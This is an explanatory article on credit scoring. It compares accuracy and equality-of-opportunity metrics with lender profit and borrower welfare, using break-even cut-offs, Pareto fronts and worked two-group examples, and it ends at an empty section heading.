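# Accuracy and fairness metrics versus profit and borrower welfare in credit decisions

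## From credit score to loan decision, lender profit and borrower welfare

Credit scoring means estimating how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, based on their financial history and circumstances. Lenders use these estimates to decide whom to approve. Researchers who study the fairness of these decisions usually judge a lending rule by its accuracy and by some measure of how differently it treats demographic groups. Accuracy is the share of applicants the rule gets right, by approving those who would repay and rejecting those who would default. Neither metric measures how much money the lender makes or loses, or how borrowers fare once they have the loan.

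In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) used a standard set of German loan applications to identify the rules that offered the best available compromises between accuracy and equal access for people who would repay. Many of these rules were poor compromises between the lender's profit and the borrowers' welfare. Gupta and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy and fairness metrics are flawed. The two ways of judging rules agree under some assumptions about costs and benefits, but not under others.

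### From the score to the decision

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for 1,000 euros for a year at 10% interest. The bank feeds her details into a statistical model and gets a score of 80%, which is an estimate of the probability that she will repay. The score is calibrated if about 80% of all applicants with a score of 80% repay, and likewise for every other score.

A model can be accurate without being calibrated. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an artificial example in which half the cases have an 80% chance of a positive outcome and the other half a 20% chance, so even the best possible model would be wrong 20% of the time. A standard regression model, fitted to 1,000 cases, was wrong 20.3% of the time, yet its probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average. Those errors would matter far more to a bank that multiplies the probabilities by sums of money than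 to one that needs only a yes or a no.

It also matters whether a credit score is used to predict default on any account or on the loan being considered. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that US lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their better-priced loans. In their data, that score corresponded to an 18% chance of default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

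Banks usually turn scores into decisions with a cut-off, approving every applicant whose score is at or above a set value. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain that the best rule for a given set of costs can generally take this form, with the level of the cut-off depending on how costly each kind of mistake is. Each bank sets its cut-offs to suit its own appetite for risk, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners. With a cut-off of 80%, the applicant above just qualifies for her loan.

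A bank could also use other rules. A shared rule has one cut-off for everybody, while a group-specific rule has a separate one for each group, such as men and women. A randomised rule approves some applicants, typically those near the cut-off, with a probability between zero and one. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) also allows for a reversed cut-off, which approves applicants below the set value and refuses those above it. An analysis meant to cover all possible rules has to include this one, even though it sounds perverse.

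### Four outcomes and two metrics

The bank's decision places each applicant in one of four groups: those who get the loan and repay it, those who get it and default, those refused who would have repaid, and those refused who would have defaulted. Outside an artificial data set, nobody observes which of the last two groups a refused applicant belongs in. This scheme also treats whether an applicant would repay as fixed in advance, whatever the bank does. Barocas and colleagues call this a major assumption and point out that it often fails when predictions lead to actions that influence the outcome.

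Accuracy is the share of applicants for whom the bank's decision matched the outcome, meaning repayers it approved and defaulters it refused.

Equality of opportunity looks at repayers alone. Hardt and colleagues proposed it as the requirement that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, for groups A and B:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

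Each side of the equation is that group's true positive rate. If a bank approves 90% of the men and 80% of the women who would repay, the gap is 10 percentage points. Researchers use this gap to measure how far a rule is from meeting the definition. The definition doesn't restrict how the bank treats people who would default.

This rests on several moral assumptions, which Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) spell out for lending in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*: a loan is worth the same to everyone who repays, only repayers have a claim to be considered, and approval rates should be equal even if equalizing them leaves every group worse off. They consider all of these debatable, and question in particular whether it is acceptable to ignore what happens to borrowers who default.

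### Putting a value on each outcome

To account for consequences, one assigns a number to each cell of a two-by-two table of decisions and outcomes. Three such tables are shown side by side below, with each cell as a row.

| Decision and outcome | Accuracy | Lender's gain in euros | Borrower welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved, repays | 1 | +100 | +10 |
| Approved, defaults | 0 | −1,000 | −5 |
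| Refused, would have repaid | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The borrower values come from Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, and Gupta and colleagues adopted them for the German data. Hertweck and colleagues give a reason for each:

- **+10:** a borrower who repays got the loan she applied for and could use it as planned.
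- **−5:** a borrower who defaults also got the loan, but ends up in debt that she cannot pay off, and the default harms her chances of borrowing again.
- **−1:** an applicant whom the bank refuses although she could have repaid must spend time applying elsewhere. The harm is small on the assumption that some other bank will say yes.
- **0:** an applicant who could not have repaid is roughly where she was before, and has missed no real opportunity.

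Only the relative sizes of the four numbers matter, since multiplying them all by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, would change no decision. The numbers express judgements, such as "a default is half as bad as a repaid loan is good", rather than measurements. Hertweck and colleagues offer them as an example of what borrowers' representatives and experts might agree on. The −1 looks the most open to question, because if every bank in town buys the same score, a refusal at one is likely to mean a refusal at all of them. Gupta and colleagues similarly note that refusal can harm people from disadvantaged groups more because they have fewer alternatives.

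The lender's column applies the profit formula of Hertweck and colleagues to the 1,000-euro loan. The lender earns the interest if the borrower repays, loses the whole loan if she defaults, and neither gains nor loses by refusing. For a repayment probability p, interest rate z and loan size s, the expected profit from approval is

p · z · s − (1 − p) · s

For the applicant with a score of 80%, the bank's expected profit is 80 − 200 = −120 euros, so a bank that wanted to maximize profit would reject her. One that wanted to maximize accuracy would approve her, because approval is the right decision four times in five. She should want the loan too, since her expected welfare is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 if she gets it and −0.8 if she does not.

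The lender and borrower conflict because they have different break-even probabilities, the repayment probability at which a party is indifferent between approval and refusal. The conflict also depends heavily on what a default costs. Hertweck and colleagues say their example is not meant to be realistic. Real lenders often recover part of a bad loan, and the share they don't recover is called the loss given default. If it were 30% instead of 100%, the bank's expected loss of 120 euros would become an expected gain of 20 euros, and the bank would approve the same applicant with the same score.

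### Whose welfare, and how to add it up

The average of the lender's column over all applicants is lender utility, usually profit. The average of the last column is borrower welfare, which includes applicants the bank refuses. Economists leave the decision of how to compare one group's welfare with another's to a social planner. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe this planner as a real or fictitious entity that represents society's preferences. They add that using accuracy is already a kind of planner's choice, because accuracy is the welfare function of a society in which everyone gains equally from a correct prediction and nothing else counts. In the table, a correct refusal would then count as much as a loan granted and repaid.

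Gupta and colleagues consider two planners. The egalitarian planner tries to minimize the gap in average welfare between groups. The Rawlsian planner tries to maximize the average welfare of the worst-off group and accepts a gap if that group gains from it.

An invented example shows that the egalitarian and Rawlsian criteria can conflict with equality of opportunity and with each other. In group A 80% of applicants would repay, and in group B 60%. In both groups the bank approves 80% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters, so equality of opportunity holds exactly. With the borrower values above, repayers average 7.8 and defaulters −1.5, so average welfare is 5.94 in group A and 4.08 in group B, a gap of 1.86. If the bank instead refuses everyone, the averages fall to −0.8 and −0.6, and the gap shrinks to 0.2. An egalitarian planner who looked only at the gap would prefer this second policy,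 while the Rawlsian planner would prefer the first. The egalitarian planner's choice makes both groups worse off, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism.

If the planner had considered only repayers, there would have been no gap. Baumann and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity is the special case in which the planner is egalitarian, ignores everyone who would default, and does not change the value of approving or refusing a repayer from group to group. In the invented case, the gap comes from the defaulters and from the different shares of repayers in the two groups. Hertweck and colleagues restrict their lending example to repayers, whereas Gupta and colleagues average over all applicants in a group.

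### Carrying rules from one space to the other

Profit and welfare have no common unit, and neither do accuracy and a gap in approval rates, so researchers plot each decision rule as a point on a plane instead of adding the two measures. In predictive space, the axes are accuracy and a prediction-based fairness metric, here the gap in true positive rates. In utility space, they are the lender's utility and the planner's assessment of borrower welfare.

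On either plane, a rule can be discarded if another rule is better on one measure and no worse on the other. For example, a rule with 74% accuracy and a gap of 8 points is worse on both measures than one with 75% and 5 points. A third rule with 73% and 2 points is kept because it is less accurate than the second but has a smaller gap. The results of the remaining rules form the Pareto front. Welfare economists use the term for states of an economy in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Here the trade-off is between two objectives instead of between people.

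Gupta and colleagues connect the two planes by a procedure they call projection:

1. Take one set of scores and a large collection of candidate rules, for instance all cut-offs from 1% to 99%.
2. Compute each rule's accuracy and its gap in true positive rates, and keep the rules on the Pareto front.
3. Freeze those rules. Their cut-offs stay exactly as they are.
4. Compute the lender's utility and the planner's assessment for each frozen rule, and keep the best of these results. They form the projected front.
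5. Go back to the full collection, choose the efficient rules by lender utility and planner's assessment directly, and compare their front with the projected one.

The scores and the applicants are the same throughout, so any difference between the fronts comes from the measures used to choose the rules. As long as both searches draw on the same rules and the same applicants, the projected front can never beat the direct one, because the direct search could have picked any of the frozen rules. The useful result is the size of the gap between the fronts, in profit and in welfare. The guarantee does not hold for new applicants, and a rule chosen directly for profit and welfare can do worse on them than expected.

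### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can establish which cut-offs are best for whom, and which types of rule can be efficient, for any population that meets the assumptions. Theory alone cannot establish how large the losses are in practice, so researchers also run thousands of rules on the same past applicants in benchmark data sets and measure the distance between the fronts. These computations are easy to repeat, but their results depend on the values researchers assign to profit and welfare.

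With simulations, researchers can drop the assumption that a loan leaves the borrower unchanged. They can let a default lower next year's score and follow two groups over many rounds of lending, but they again have to choose the size of the effect. Lenders' own records show what banks actually optimise, what a default costs them and whether they looked for fairer rules. But the records have a large gap, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

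Randomised approvals provide some of the missing evidence. When a lender approves some borderline applicants by lottery, researchers can compare them with similar applicants who lost the lottery and measure how the loan affected the borrower. The values +10 and −5 are stand-ins for this effect. The estimates apply to applicants near the approval cutoff, for one kind of loan in one market.

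## Theory: why accuracy and profit choose different cut-offs

In the 1,000-euro example, a bank that wants profit refuses the applicant with a score of 80%, and a bank that wants accuracy approves her. If the score is calibrated, the best cut-off for each objective is its own break-even probability.

### From stakes to cut-offs

Suppose a lender gains G when a borrower repays, loses L when she defaults, and neither gains nor loses by refusing her. If she repays with probability p, the expected profit from approving her is

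pG − (1 − p)L

This is zero when

p = L / (G + L)

Approving an applicant makes money on average if their probability of repayment is above the break-even value, and loses money if it is below. A lender with enough funds for everyone it wants to approve therefore earns most by approving everybody above that value and nobody below it. If the lender gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default, the break-even probability is 50/60, or 0.833.

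For a simple one-year loan, the gain from repayment, G, is the interest rate times the size of the loan, and the loss from default, L, is the share of the loan lost (the loss given default) times the size. The size cancels out when calculating the cut-off. At 10% interest, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.909 if a default loses the whole loan, 0.75 if it loses 30%, and 0.5 if it loses 10%. These figures leave out the cost of raising and administering the money, which would reduce the gain and raise the cut-off.

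Refusing a loan can also have consequences, as it does for borrowers. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the cut-off for any two-by-two table of decisions and outcomes. If r is the advantage of approving rather than refusing someone who would repay, and d is the advantage of refusing rather than approving someone who would default, the break-even probability of repayment is d / (d + r).

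| Objective | r | d | Break-even probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lender that gains 10 and loses 50 | 10 | 50 | 0.833 |
| Borrower (+10, −5, −1, 0) | 11 | 5 | 0.3125 |

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so its cut-off is 0.5. Approval changes the borrower's payoff from −1 to +10 if she repays and from 0 to −5 if she doesn't, so her cut-off is 5/(11 + 5) = 5/16, or about 31%. An applicant with a 40% predicted chance of repaying would want the loan, but both the lender and someone maximizing accuracy would refuse it. At 70%, only the lender would refuse.

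*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same result in terms of regret, the average cost of wrong decisions. If approving a defaulter costs c and refusing a repayer costs 1 − c, the best cut-off for a calibrated model is to approve applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is above c. Accuracy equals one minus twice the regret at c = 1/2. The paper also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no predictions at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and at FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness.

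The UCI Machine Learning Repository distributes the German credit data with a cost of 5 for accepting a bad customer, 1 for rejecting a good one and 0 for correct decisions. These costs imply a much higher cut-off, again 0.833. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the customer would have repaid, so refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one should have the same cost.

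Elkan is right about the accounting, but correcting it would not move the cut-off, because r and d would stay the same. The baseline does matter to a planner comparing groups with different shares of repayers. If a refusal cost a repayer nothing and a repaid loan were worth 11 instead of 10, borrowers would still break even at 5/16, but the welfare gap between the groups could change.

### Two groups and sixteen rules

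In an invented example, groups A and B are the same size. The lender knows each applicant's exact repayment probability, which takes one of three values. It gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default.

| Repayment probability | Share of A | Share of B | Profit if approved | Borrower welfare if approved | Borrower welfare if refused |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 60% | 30% | 7 | 9.25 | −0.95 |
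| 0.70 | 30% | 40% | −8 | 5.50 | −0.70 |
| 0.40 | 10% | 30% | −26 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

At the middle level, the lender expects a loss of 8 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8), and it wants to lend only to the top level. Lending to the top two levels gives the highest accuracy, and applicants at all three levels would be better off with a loan.

In each group the lender can approve nobody, the top level, the top two levels or everybody. That makes 16 pairs of rules, excluding randomised and reversed ones. The results for each group are as follows.

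| Approved | Accuracy, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | Profit, A / B | Borrower welfare, A / B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.0% / 31.5% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −0.82 / −0.685 |
| Top | 72.0% / 58.5% | 0.695 / 0.416 | 4.2 / 2.1 | 5.30 / 2.375 |
| Top two | 84.0% / 74.5% | 0.951 / 0.825 | 1.8 / −1.1 | 7.16 / 4.855 |
| All | 82.0% / 68.5% | 1 / 1 | −0.8 / −8.9 | 7.30 / 5.275 |

Group A's 84% accuracy is the sum of the 57% and 21% who get a loan and repay it and the 6% whom the lender refuses and who would have defaulted. The two groups are the same size, so overall accuracy and profit are the averages of their figures.

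The Pareto front in predictive space consists of the pairs (top two, top two), (top two, all) and (all, all), where group A's rule comes first. If the planner is Rawlsian, the front in utility space consists of (top, top), (top, top two) and (top, all). No pair is on both fronts.

| Rule (A, B) | Accuracy | True positive gap | Profit | Worst-off group's welfare | Welfare gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
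| *Predictive front* | | | | | |
| Top two, top two | 79.25% | 0.126 | 0.35 | 4.855 | 2.305 |
| Top two, all | 76.25% | 0.049 | −3.55 | 5.275 | 1.885 |
| All, all | 75.25% | 0 | −4.85 | 5.275 | 2.025 |
| *Rawlsian front* | | | | | |
| Top, top | 65.25% | 0.279 | 3.15 | 2.375 | 2.925 |
| Top, top two | 73.25% | 0.130 | 1.55 | 4.855 | 0.445 |
| Top, all | 70.25% | 0.305 | −2.35 | 5.275 | 0.025 |

The rule (top two, top two) is more accurate than (top, top two), 79.25% against 73.25%, and has a slightly smaller gap in true positive rates, so anyone judging by these predictive metrics would reject the second rule. But the second rule earns 1.55 per applicant instead of 0.35. Group B is the worst off under both rules, with the same welfare of 4.855, and the welfare gap is 0.445 under the second rule, compared with 2.305 under the first. Rawlsian and egalitarian planners would therefore both reject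 the first rule.

The rules differ only in whether they approve the middle level of group A. Approving these applicants costs the lender 8 each, and they make up 15% of all applicants, so profit differs by 1.20. Profit also differs by 1.20 between (top two, all) and (top, all). A Rawlsian planner places no value on the loans to group A's middle level, because group A is already better off.

Without the loan, the welfare of each of those applicants falls from 5.5 to −0.7. Average borrower welfare over both groups falls from 6.01 to 5.08, so a planner who adds up everybody's welfare would not consider the first rule dominated. For that planner, all three rules on the predictive front are efficient. The predictive front fails completely in this example only if the planner cares about the worst-off group or the gap, and not about the total.

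The result also depends on letting the lender set a different cut-off for each group. The pair (top, top two) holds group A to a stricter standard than group B. If the lender must use one cut-off for everybody, only four of the sixteen pairs remain. Approving everybody then becomes efficient for profit and Rawlsian welfare, as does approving the top two levels in both groups. The predictive front then leaves out only (top, top), which is the most profitable rule.

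The levelling-down objection applies again to an egalitarian planner who considers only the welfare gap. Refusing every applicant yields no profit and a welfare gap of 0.135. Every rule with a smaller gap loses money, so refusing everyone is on the egalitarian front.

### How the result changes with the cost of default

If a default costs the lender 1 instead of 50 and everything else stays the same, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 1/11, or 0.091, and wants to approve all three levels. Lending to everyone earns 7.28 per applicant and gives the worst-off group 5.275. No other pair does better on either measure, so this rule is the only one on the Rawlsian front. It is also on the predictive front.

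Even so, accuracy is not a good guide to profit. The rule that both fronts share is the least accurate of the three on the predictive front. The most accurate, (top two, top two), earns 6.60 and leaves group B at 4.855. It gains four points of accuracy by refusing applicants who are more likely to default than repay. At these prices, though, those applicants are profitable, and they would benefit from the loan. With an egalitarian planner, the efficient rules are now (all, all), (top two, all) and (top, all), and the first two are on the predictive front. Refusing everyone is no longer efficient.

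Between these extremes, the two fronts change from agreement to complete disagreement at one particular loss.

| Loss on default, with a gain of 10 | Lender's break-even probability | Rawlsian front | Also on the predictive front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6.7 | Below 0.4 | (all, all) | 1 of 1 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 | (top two, top two), (top two, all) | 2 of 2 |
| 23.3 to 190 | 0.7 to 0.95 | (top, top), (top, top two), (top, all) | 0 of 3 |

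For a loan at 10% interest, a loss of 23.3 corresponds to a loss given default of about 23%. In this population, all the Rawlsian-efficient rules are among the accuracy-optimal ones if the lender recovers more than about 77% of each bad loan, and none are if it recovers less. The change is abrupt because there are only three levels of risk. With a continuous range of scores, the fronts would probably diverge more gradually.

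### When efficient rules carry over

A Pareto front depends only on the order in which each axis places the rules, not on the units. If profit and accuracy put all rules in the same order, and the planner ranks them in the same order as the gap in true positive rates, the two fronts contain the same rules for any population.

Take performance first. Let R be the share of applicants who get a loan and repay it, F the share who get one and default, and D the share who would default if approved. Then

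accuracy = R + D − F

profit = G·R − L·F

If G = L, profit equals G × (accuracy − D). D does not depend on the lender's decisions, so accuracy and profit rank all decision rules in the same order. For the simple loan, G = L only if the loss given default equals the interest rate.

For fairness, the planner must meet the conditions that Baumann and colleagues proved for equality of opportunity. She must look only at the welfare gap between groups, count only repayers, and value approval and refusal identically in both groups. With the borrower values above, a group's repayers have an average welfare of 11 × (true positive rate) − 1, so the welfare gap between the two groups' repayers is always 11 times the gap in true positive rates. Wilms and Heitz also treat the true positive rate as a special case of expected borrower utility, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their framework reproduces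 standard fairness metrics in certain configurations.

Fronts can also match by chance. If nobody has a score between 0.5 and the lender's break-even probability, the most accurate rule is also the most profitable one. That happened in the middle row of the last table, even though the planner was Rawlsian and counted defaulters. If approving everyone is best for the lender and for each group, as with the low default loss, the front in utility space is a single rule, which also has no gap in true positive rates. A change in who applies or in what a default costs can end such a match.

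Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, examine whether fairness constraints could amount to welfare judgements. They do not consider profit. They compare two designers of a decision rule. One maximizes accuracy subject to a fairness constraint such as equality of opportunity. The other maximizes a sum over groups that rises with each group's welfare but can give less weight to gains for groups that are already well off. The more she discounts those gains, the closer her objective is to a Rawlsian one.

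Suppose, in Liang and Lu's medical example, that 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group need a treatment, and a doctor can observe only each patient's group. (Liang and Lu allow any share above one half.) The welfare designer, who values correct treatment decisions equally for all patients, treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so 80% of the decisions in each group are correct. The constraint requires equal treatment rates among patients who need the treatment. Because the doctor can't otherwise tell patients apart, both groups must then have the same chance of treatment, and the share of correct decisions across both groups drops to 50%. The two designers would still choose different rules if the constraint allowed a moderate gap in treatment rates, because the welfare designer's rule has the largest gap possible.

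The general theorem is that for any designer of the first kind and any designer of the second kind, there is some population on which their choices differ. They can agree on other populations. For example, if most patients in both groups needed the treatment, both designers could treat everybody. The theorem does not contradict Baumann and colleagues. Their planner cares only about the gap among repayers and would let both groups lose to close it, and Liang and Lu exclude such planners.

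Liang and Lu conclude only that fairness constraints need a justification other than this sort of welfare, not that they are misguided. Some people would argue that applicants are owed equal treatment regardless of its effects. But a regulator who defends equality of opportunity on the grounds that it benefits borrowers has to check separately whether it does. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) showed that tightening a parity constraint can leave both groups worse off, so always preferring the "fairer" rule would sometimes mean rejecting one that is better for both groups.

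### Accuracy as a choice of weights

Rosenfeld and Xu define welfare as the average of people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight that the planner chooses. They treat accuracy as a special case in which everyone has the same weight. Since no model is right about everybody, they regard correct predictions as a scarce resource, and choosing a model as deciding who gets them. Maximizing accuracy gives correct predictions to as many people as possible, regardless of who they are or how much a correct prediction is worth to them.

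In the lending example, a correct decision is worth 11 more than a mistake to a borrower who would repay, and 5 more to one who would default. For the lender, the differences are 10 and 50. Average borrower welfare and profit are therefore both weighted versions of accuracy, apart from a constant that no decision can change. Maximizing plain accuracy weights the two kinds of applicant equally, which suits neither the lender nor the borrowers.

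These weights treat all repayers alike, although a loan that saves a business is worth more than one that replaces a working television. A bank can't rely on asking applicants how much a loan is worth to them, because they would have an incentive to exaggerate. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, propose an auction to address this problem for predictions that people want to be correct, such as medical diagnoses or career advice. People whose data are used to train the model bid for a correct prediction about themselves, and the bids become weights in the training. Those who get a correct prediction pay the lowest bid that would still have secured it, which is often zero. Under this rule, nobody can gain by misstating how much a correct prediction is worth to them, and people who use the finished model pay nothing.

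Sadi and colleagues tested such weights on a public data set for predicting income. When they based the values on people's weekly working hours, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5%, often with little loss of accuracy. When they made the value of a correct prediction depend on the outcome, welfare rose by 23% and accuracy fell by 21%. The second case is closer to lending, where the stakes differ between repayers and defaulters.

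Both results rest on values the researchers made up, so they indicate how much could be at stake but not how much people's values really differ. The auction would also be awkward for a bank, because bids in money depend on how much people have, and credit applicants are often short of it.

One reply to Rosenfeld and Xu is that better data and models will eventually solve the problem. With a perfect model, the lender in the two-group example would approve exactly the people who will repay. Accuracy would be 100%, the gap in true positive rates would be zero, and no other rule could produce more profit or higher welfare for either group. The choice of cut-off is disputed only for people whose repayment is uncertain, and there are fewer of them each time prediction improves. Even with a perfect model, average welfare would be 8.20 in group A and 6.85 in group B, because fewer people in B can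 repay, so an egalitarian would still object. Rosenfeld and Xu answer that scarcity is a feature of any social system, however good the technology, though they accept that they may turn out to be wrong.

### Keeping the score and moving the cut-off

Rosenfeld and Xu also discuss the view that prediction and policy can be developed separately and combined later. This view is the best defence of predictive metrics in lending. All sixteen rules in the example use the same scores, so a bank that wants more profit than (top two, top two) yields doesn't need a new model. It can raise the cut-off for group A, if the law allows it.

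The defence has strong support. Elkan recommended training a model on the data as they are, then using its probabilities to compute the best decisions. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that even a preference for equity would not change how a social planner trains an algorithm she builds herself. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found a similar result for judges who decide which defendants to detain. Under several fairness constraints, the best rules used the same risk scores and changed only the cut-offs for each group.

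If so, the mistake is using predictive metrics to choose decisions. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, separate the prediction model from the function that turns its output into a decision. They point out that the usual definition of equality of opportunity assumes that a given prediction always leads to the same decision. Without that assumption, a gap in true positive rates applies to one cut-off, and the bank can choose another.

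However, this argument supports the use of good probabilities, and accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 measures those poorly. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which in effect averages the cost of wrong decisions over all possible cut-offs. They also derive a version that covers only a plausible range of cut-offs. For loans at 10% interest, a lender that expects to lose between 30% and 100% of a bad loan could use a range of 0.75 to 0.91.

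Moving the cut-off doesn't work if the score is badly calibrated. Suppose the model in the example gave applicants at the middle level a score of 0.85 instead of 0.7. At a cut-off of 0.5 no decision would change, so accuracy would stay the same. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.833 would approve these applicants and lose 8 on each of them on average.

The lender can correct this if the model still ranks applicants correctly. Elkan suggests testing different cut-offs on the data to find the best one. His example is naive Bayes, a simple type of model that usually ranks cases correctly but tends to give probabilities that are too extreme. Flores and colleagues note that choosing the cut-off this way amounts to recalibrating the score. The lender needs repayment records for people near the new cut-off to do this, and it has none for applicants it refused.

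A model can also be calibrated but too crude. For example, a model that cannot tell the top level from the middle level would still be calibrated if it gave everyone in those two levels the average for the two levels in their group, 0.867 in A and 0.807 in B. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would lead to the same decisions as the finer model, with the same accuracy of 79.25% and the same gap in true positive rates. At a cut-off of 0.833, however, the lender would approve the top two levels in A and nobody in B, and its profit would be 0.90 per applicant, against 3.15 with the finer model. Changing the cut-off cannot separate the two levels within a group, because they have the same score. A developer who selects models by accuracy has no reason to prefer the finer model.

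Finally, potential gains and losses vary between loans. *Example Dependent Cost Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* criticizes earlier work for assuming that a mistake costs the same for every customer, even though credit lines, terms and interest rates vary. If a lender loses 30% of the amount lent when a borrower defaults, it needs a repayment probability of 85.7% to break even at 5% interest, but only 60% at 20% interest. It should therefore refuse an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying at the lower rate and approve her at the higher one, so no single cut-off is right for both loans. The lender can still use the score if it calculates each loan's expected profit separately.

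Even that can go wrong if the score is calibrated only on average. Suppose that half the applicants with a score of 80% want 1,000 euros and repay 90% of the time, while the other half want 10,000 euros and repay 70% of the time. At 10% interest and a loss of 30% of the loan on default, the score implies an average profit of 110 euros per loan. But the bank would make 60 euros on each small loan and lose 200 on each large one, an average loss of 70 euros.

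## Theory: which lending rules are efficient for profit and welfare

In the two-group example, each of the sixteen rules approved either everyone or nobody at a given level of risk. A lender could also hold a lottery among similar applicants, or approve the riskiest applicants and refuse the safest, and such a rule might beat all sixteen.

### Why efficient rules are cut-offs

Wilms and Heitz proved that every Pareto-optimal rule is a cut-off on repayment probability within each group, with no random decisions, if the lender may use a separate rule for each group and the planner judges rules by a single number computed from the groups' average welfare. The cut-off may be reversed, so that the lender approves the applicants below it.

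The theorem applies whether the planner is egalitarian, Rawlsian or something else, and it allows the planner to average over repayers only or over approved applicants only. It assumes only that the lender prefers to approve people who would repay and refuse people who would default. Earlier theorems covered particular constraints, such as equal approval rates, and only when the lender met them in full. This theorem also covers rules that reduce a gap without closing it.

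The proof works by exchanging loans. For the lender that gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default, approving an applicant with repayment probability p changes expected profit by 60p − 50. With the borrower values used so far, it changes the applicant's expected welfare by 16p − 5. Suppose the lender has approved 102 people in group A with a probability of 0.70 and refused 62 people in the same group with a probability of 0.95. If it reversed these decisions, the effects would be:

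- **Welfare:** the 102 people would lose 6.2 each and the 62 would gain 10.2 each. Both totals are 632.4, so group A's average would not change.
- **Profit:** the lender would avoid 102 expected losses of 8 and make 62 expected gains of 7, which adds up to 1,250.

The exchange leaves the planner indifferent and the lender better off, so the original rule was not efficient. At these stakes, the lender can make such an exchange whenever it approves a riskier applicant and refuses a safer one who would also benefit from a loan. If approval is by lottery at two levels of risk, the lender can likewise shift chances of approval from one level to the other. When no profitable exchange remains, the rule is a cut-off.

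### When a reversed cut-off is efficient

A reversed cut-off can be efficient only if the borrower's break-even probability lies between 0 and 1. If every approval counts as a benefit, however likely the applicant is to default, ordinary cut-offs are enough. The borrower in the lending example meets this condition, with a break-even probability of 0.3125.

Whether a reversed cut-off is useful then depends mostly on which party is stricter. When the lender is stricter, as in the example, a reversed cut-off would mean lending only to people below 0.3125, whom a loan harms on average. Its only use would be to make a group worse off than if the lender refused everyone.

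A lenient lender has a better reason to refuse its safest applicants. If a default costs it 1 instead of 50, it wants to approve everybody in both groups, which leaves group A ahead by 2.025 in welfare. Everyone in group B is already approved, so the lender can close the gap only by making group A worse off. Refusing an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.95 costs the lender 9.45 and lowers welfare by 10.2, so it loses 0.93 of profit per unit of welfare removed. Refusing an applicant at 0.40 costs 3.40 but lowers welfare by only 1.4, a loss of 2.43 per unit. The lender therefore gives up the least profit by refusing the people in group A who would gain most from a loan.

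This also happens in Wilms and Heitz's example of two invented groups of equal size. Repayment probabilities follow a smooth distribution with a mean of 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. The lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of one third. Wilms and Heitz tried 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 reversed cut-offs for each group, or four million pairs of rules.

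When every approval was worth 1 to the applicant, all the efficient rules were ordinary cut-offs. When an approval was instead worth +1 to an applicant who succeeds and −1 to one who fails, applicants broke even at a 0.5 probability of success. Both groups still had ordinary cut-offs for welfare gaps above 0.18, but group 1 had a reversed cut-off for gaps below 0.18.

The cut-offs change oddly along the front even before the reversal. At the most profitable point, both are at 0.33. When the gap has shrunk to 0.18, the cut-off for group 0 has risen to 0.42, and the lender approves everyone in group 1. Group 0 is better off as a result, because applicants between 0.33 and 0.42 are more likely to fail than succeed and would be harmed by approval. The lender now approves applicants like these in group 1, which leaves that group worse off. To reduce the gap further, the lender starts refusing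 the most promising members of group 1.

Under the borrower values for lending, a lender that gains 10 from a repaid loan is more lenient than its borrowers only if a default costs it less than about 4.5. If the 10 is interest on a loan of 100, the lender would have to recover more than 95% of the loan after a default. That might be possible for a well-secured loan but is unlikely for credit card debt.

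A lender could also adopt group-specific rules without intending to. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing algorithm that searches for compromises between accuracy and equal approval rates, using US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Although the algorithm had no access to the protected attribute, its solutions with near-equal approval rates used a different, somewhat blurred cut-off for each group, because other features in the data reveal much about group membership. They expect other algorithms to do the same, though they offer this single case as anecdotal evidence. If the efficient rule is a reversed cut-off, an opaque model might also move towards that.

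### The case for lotteries

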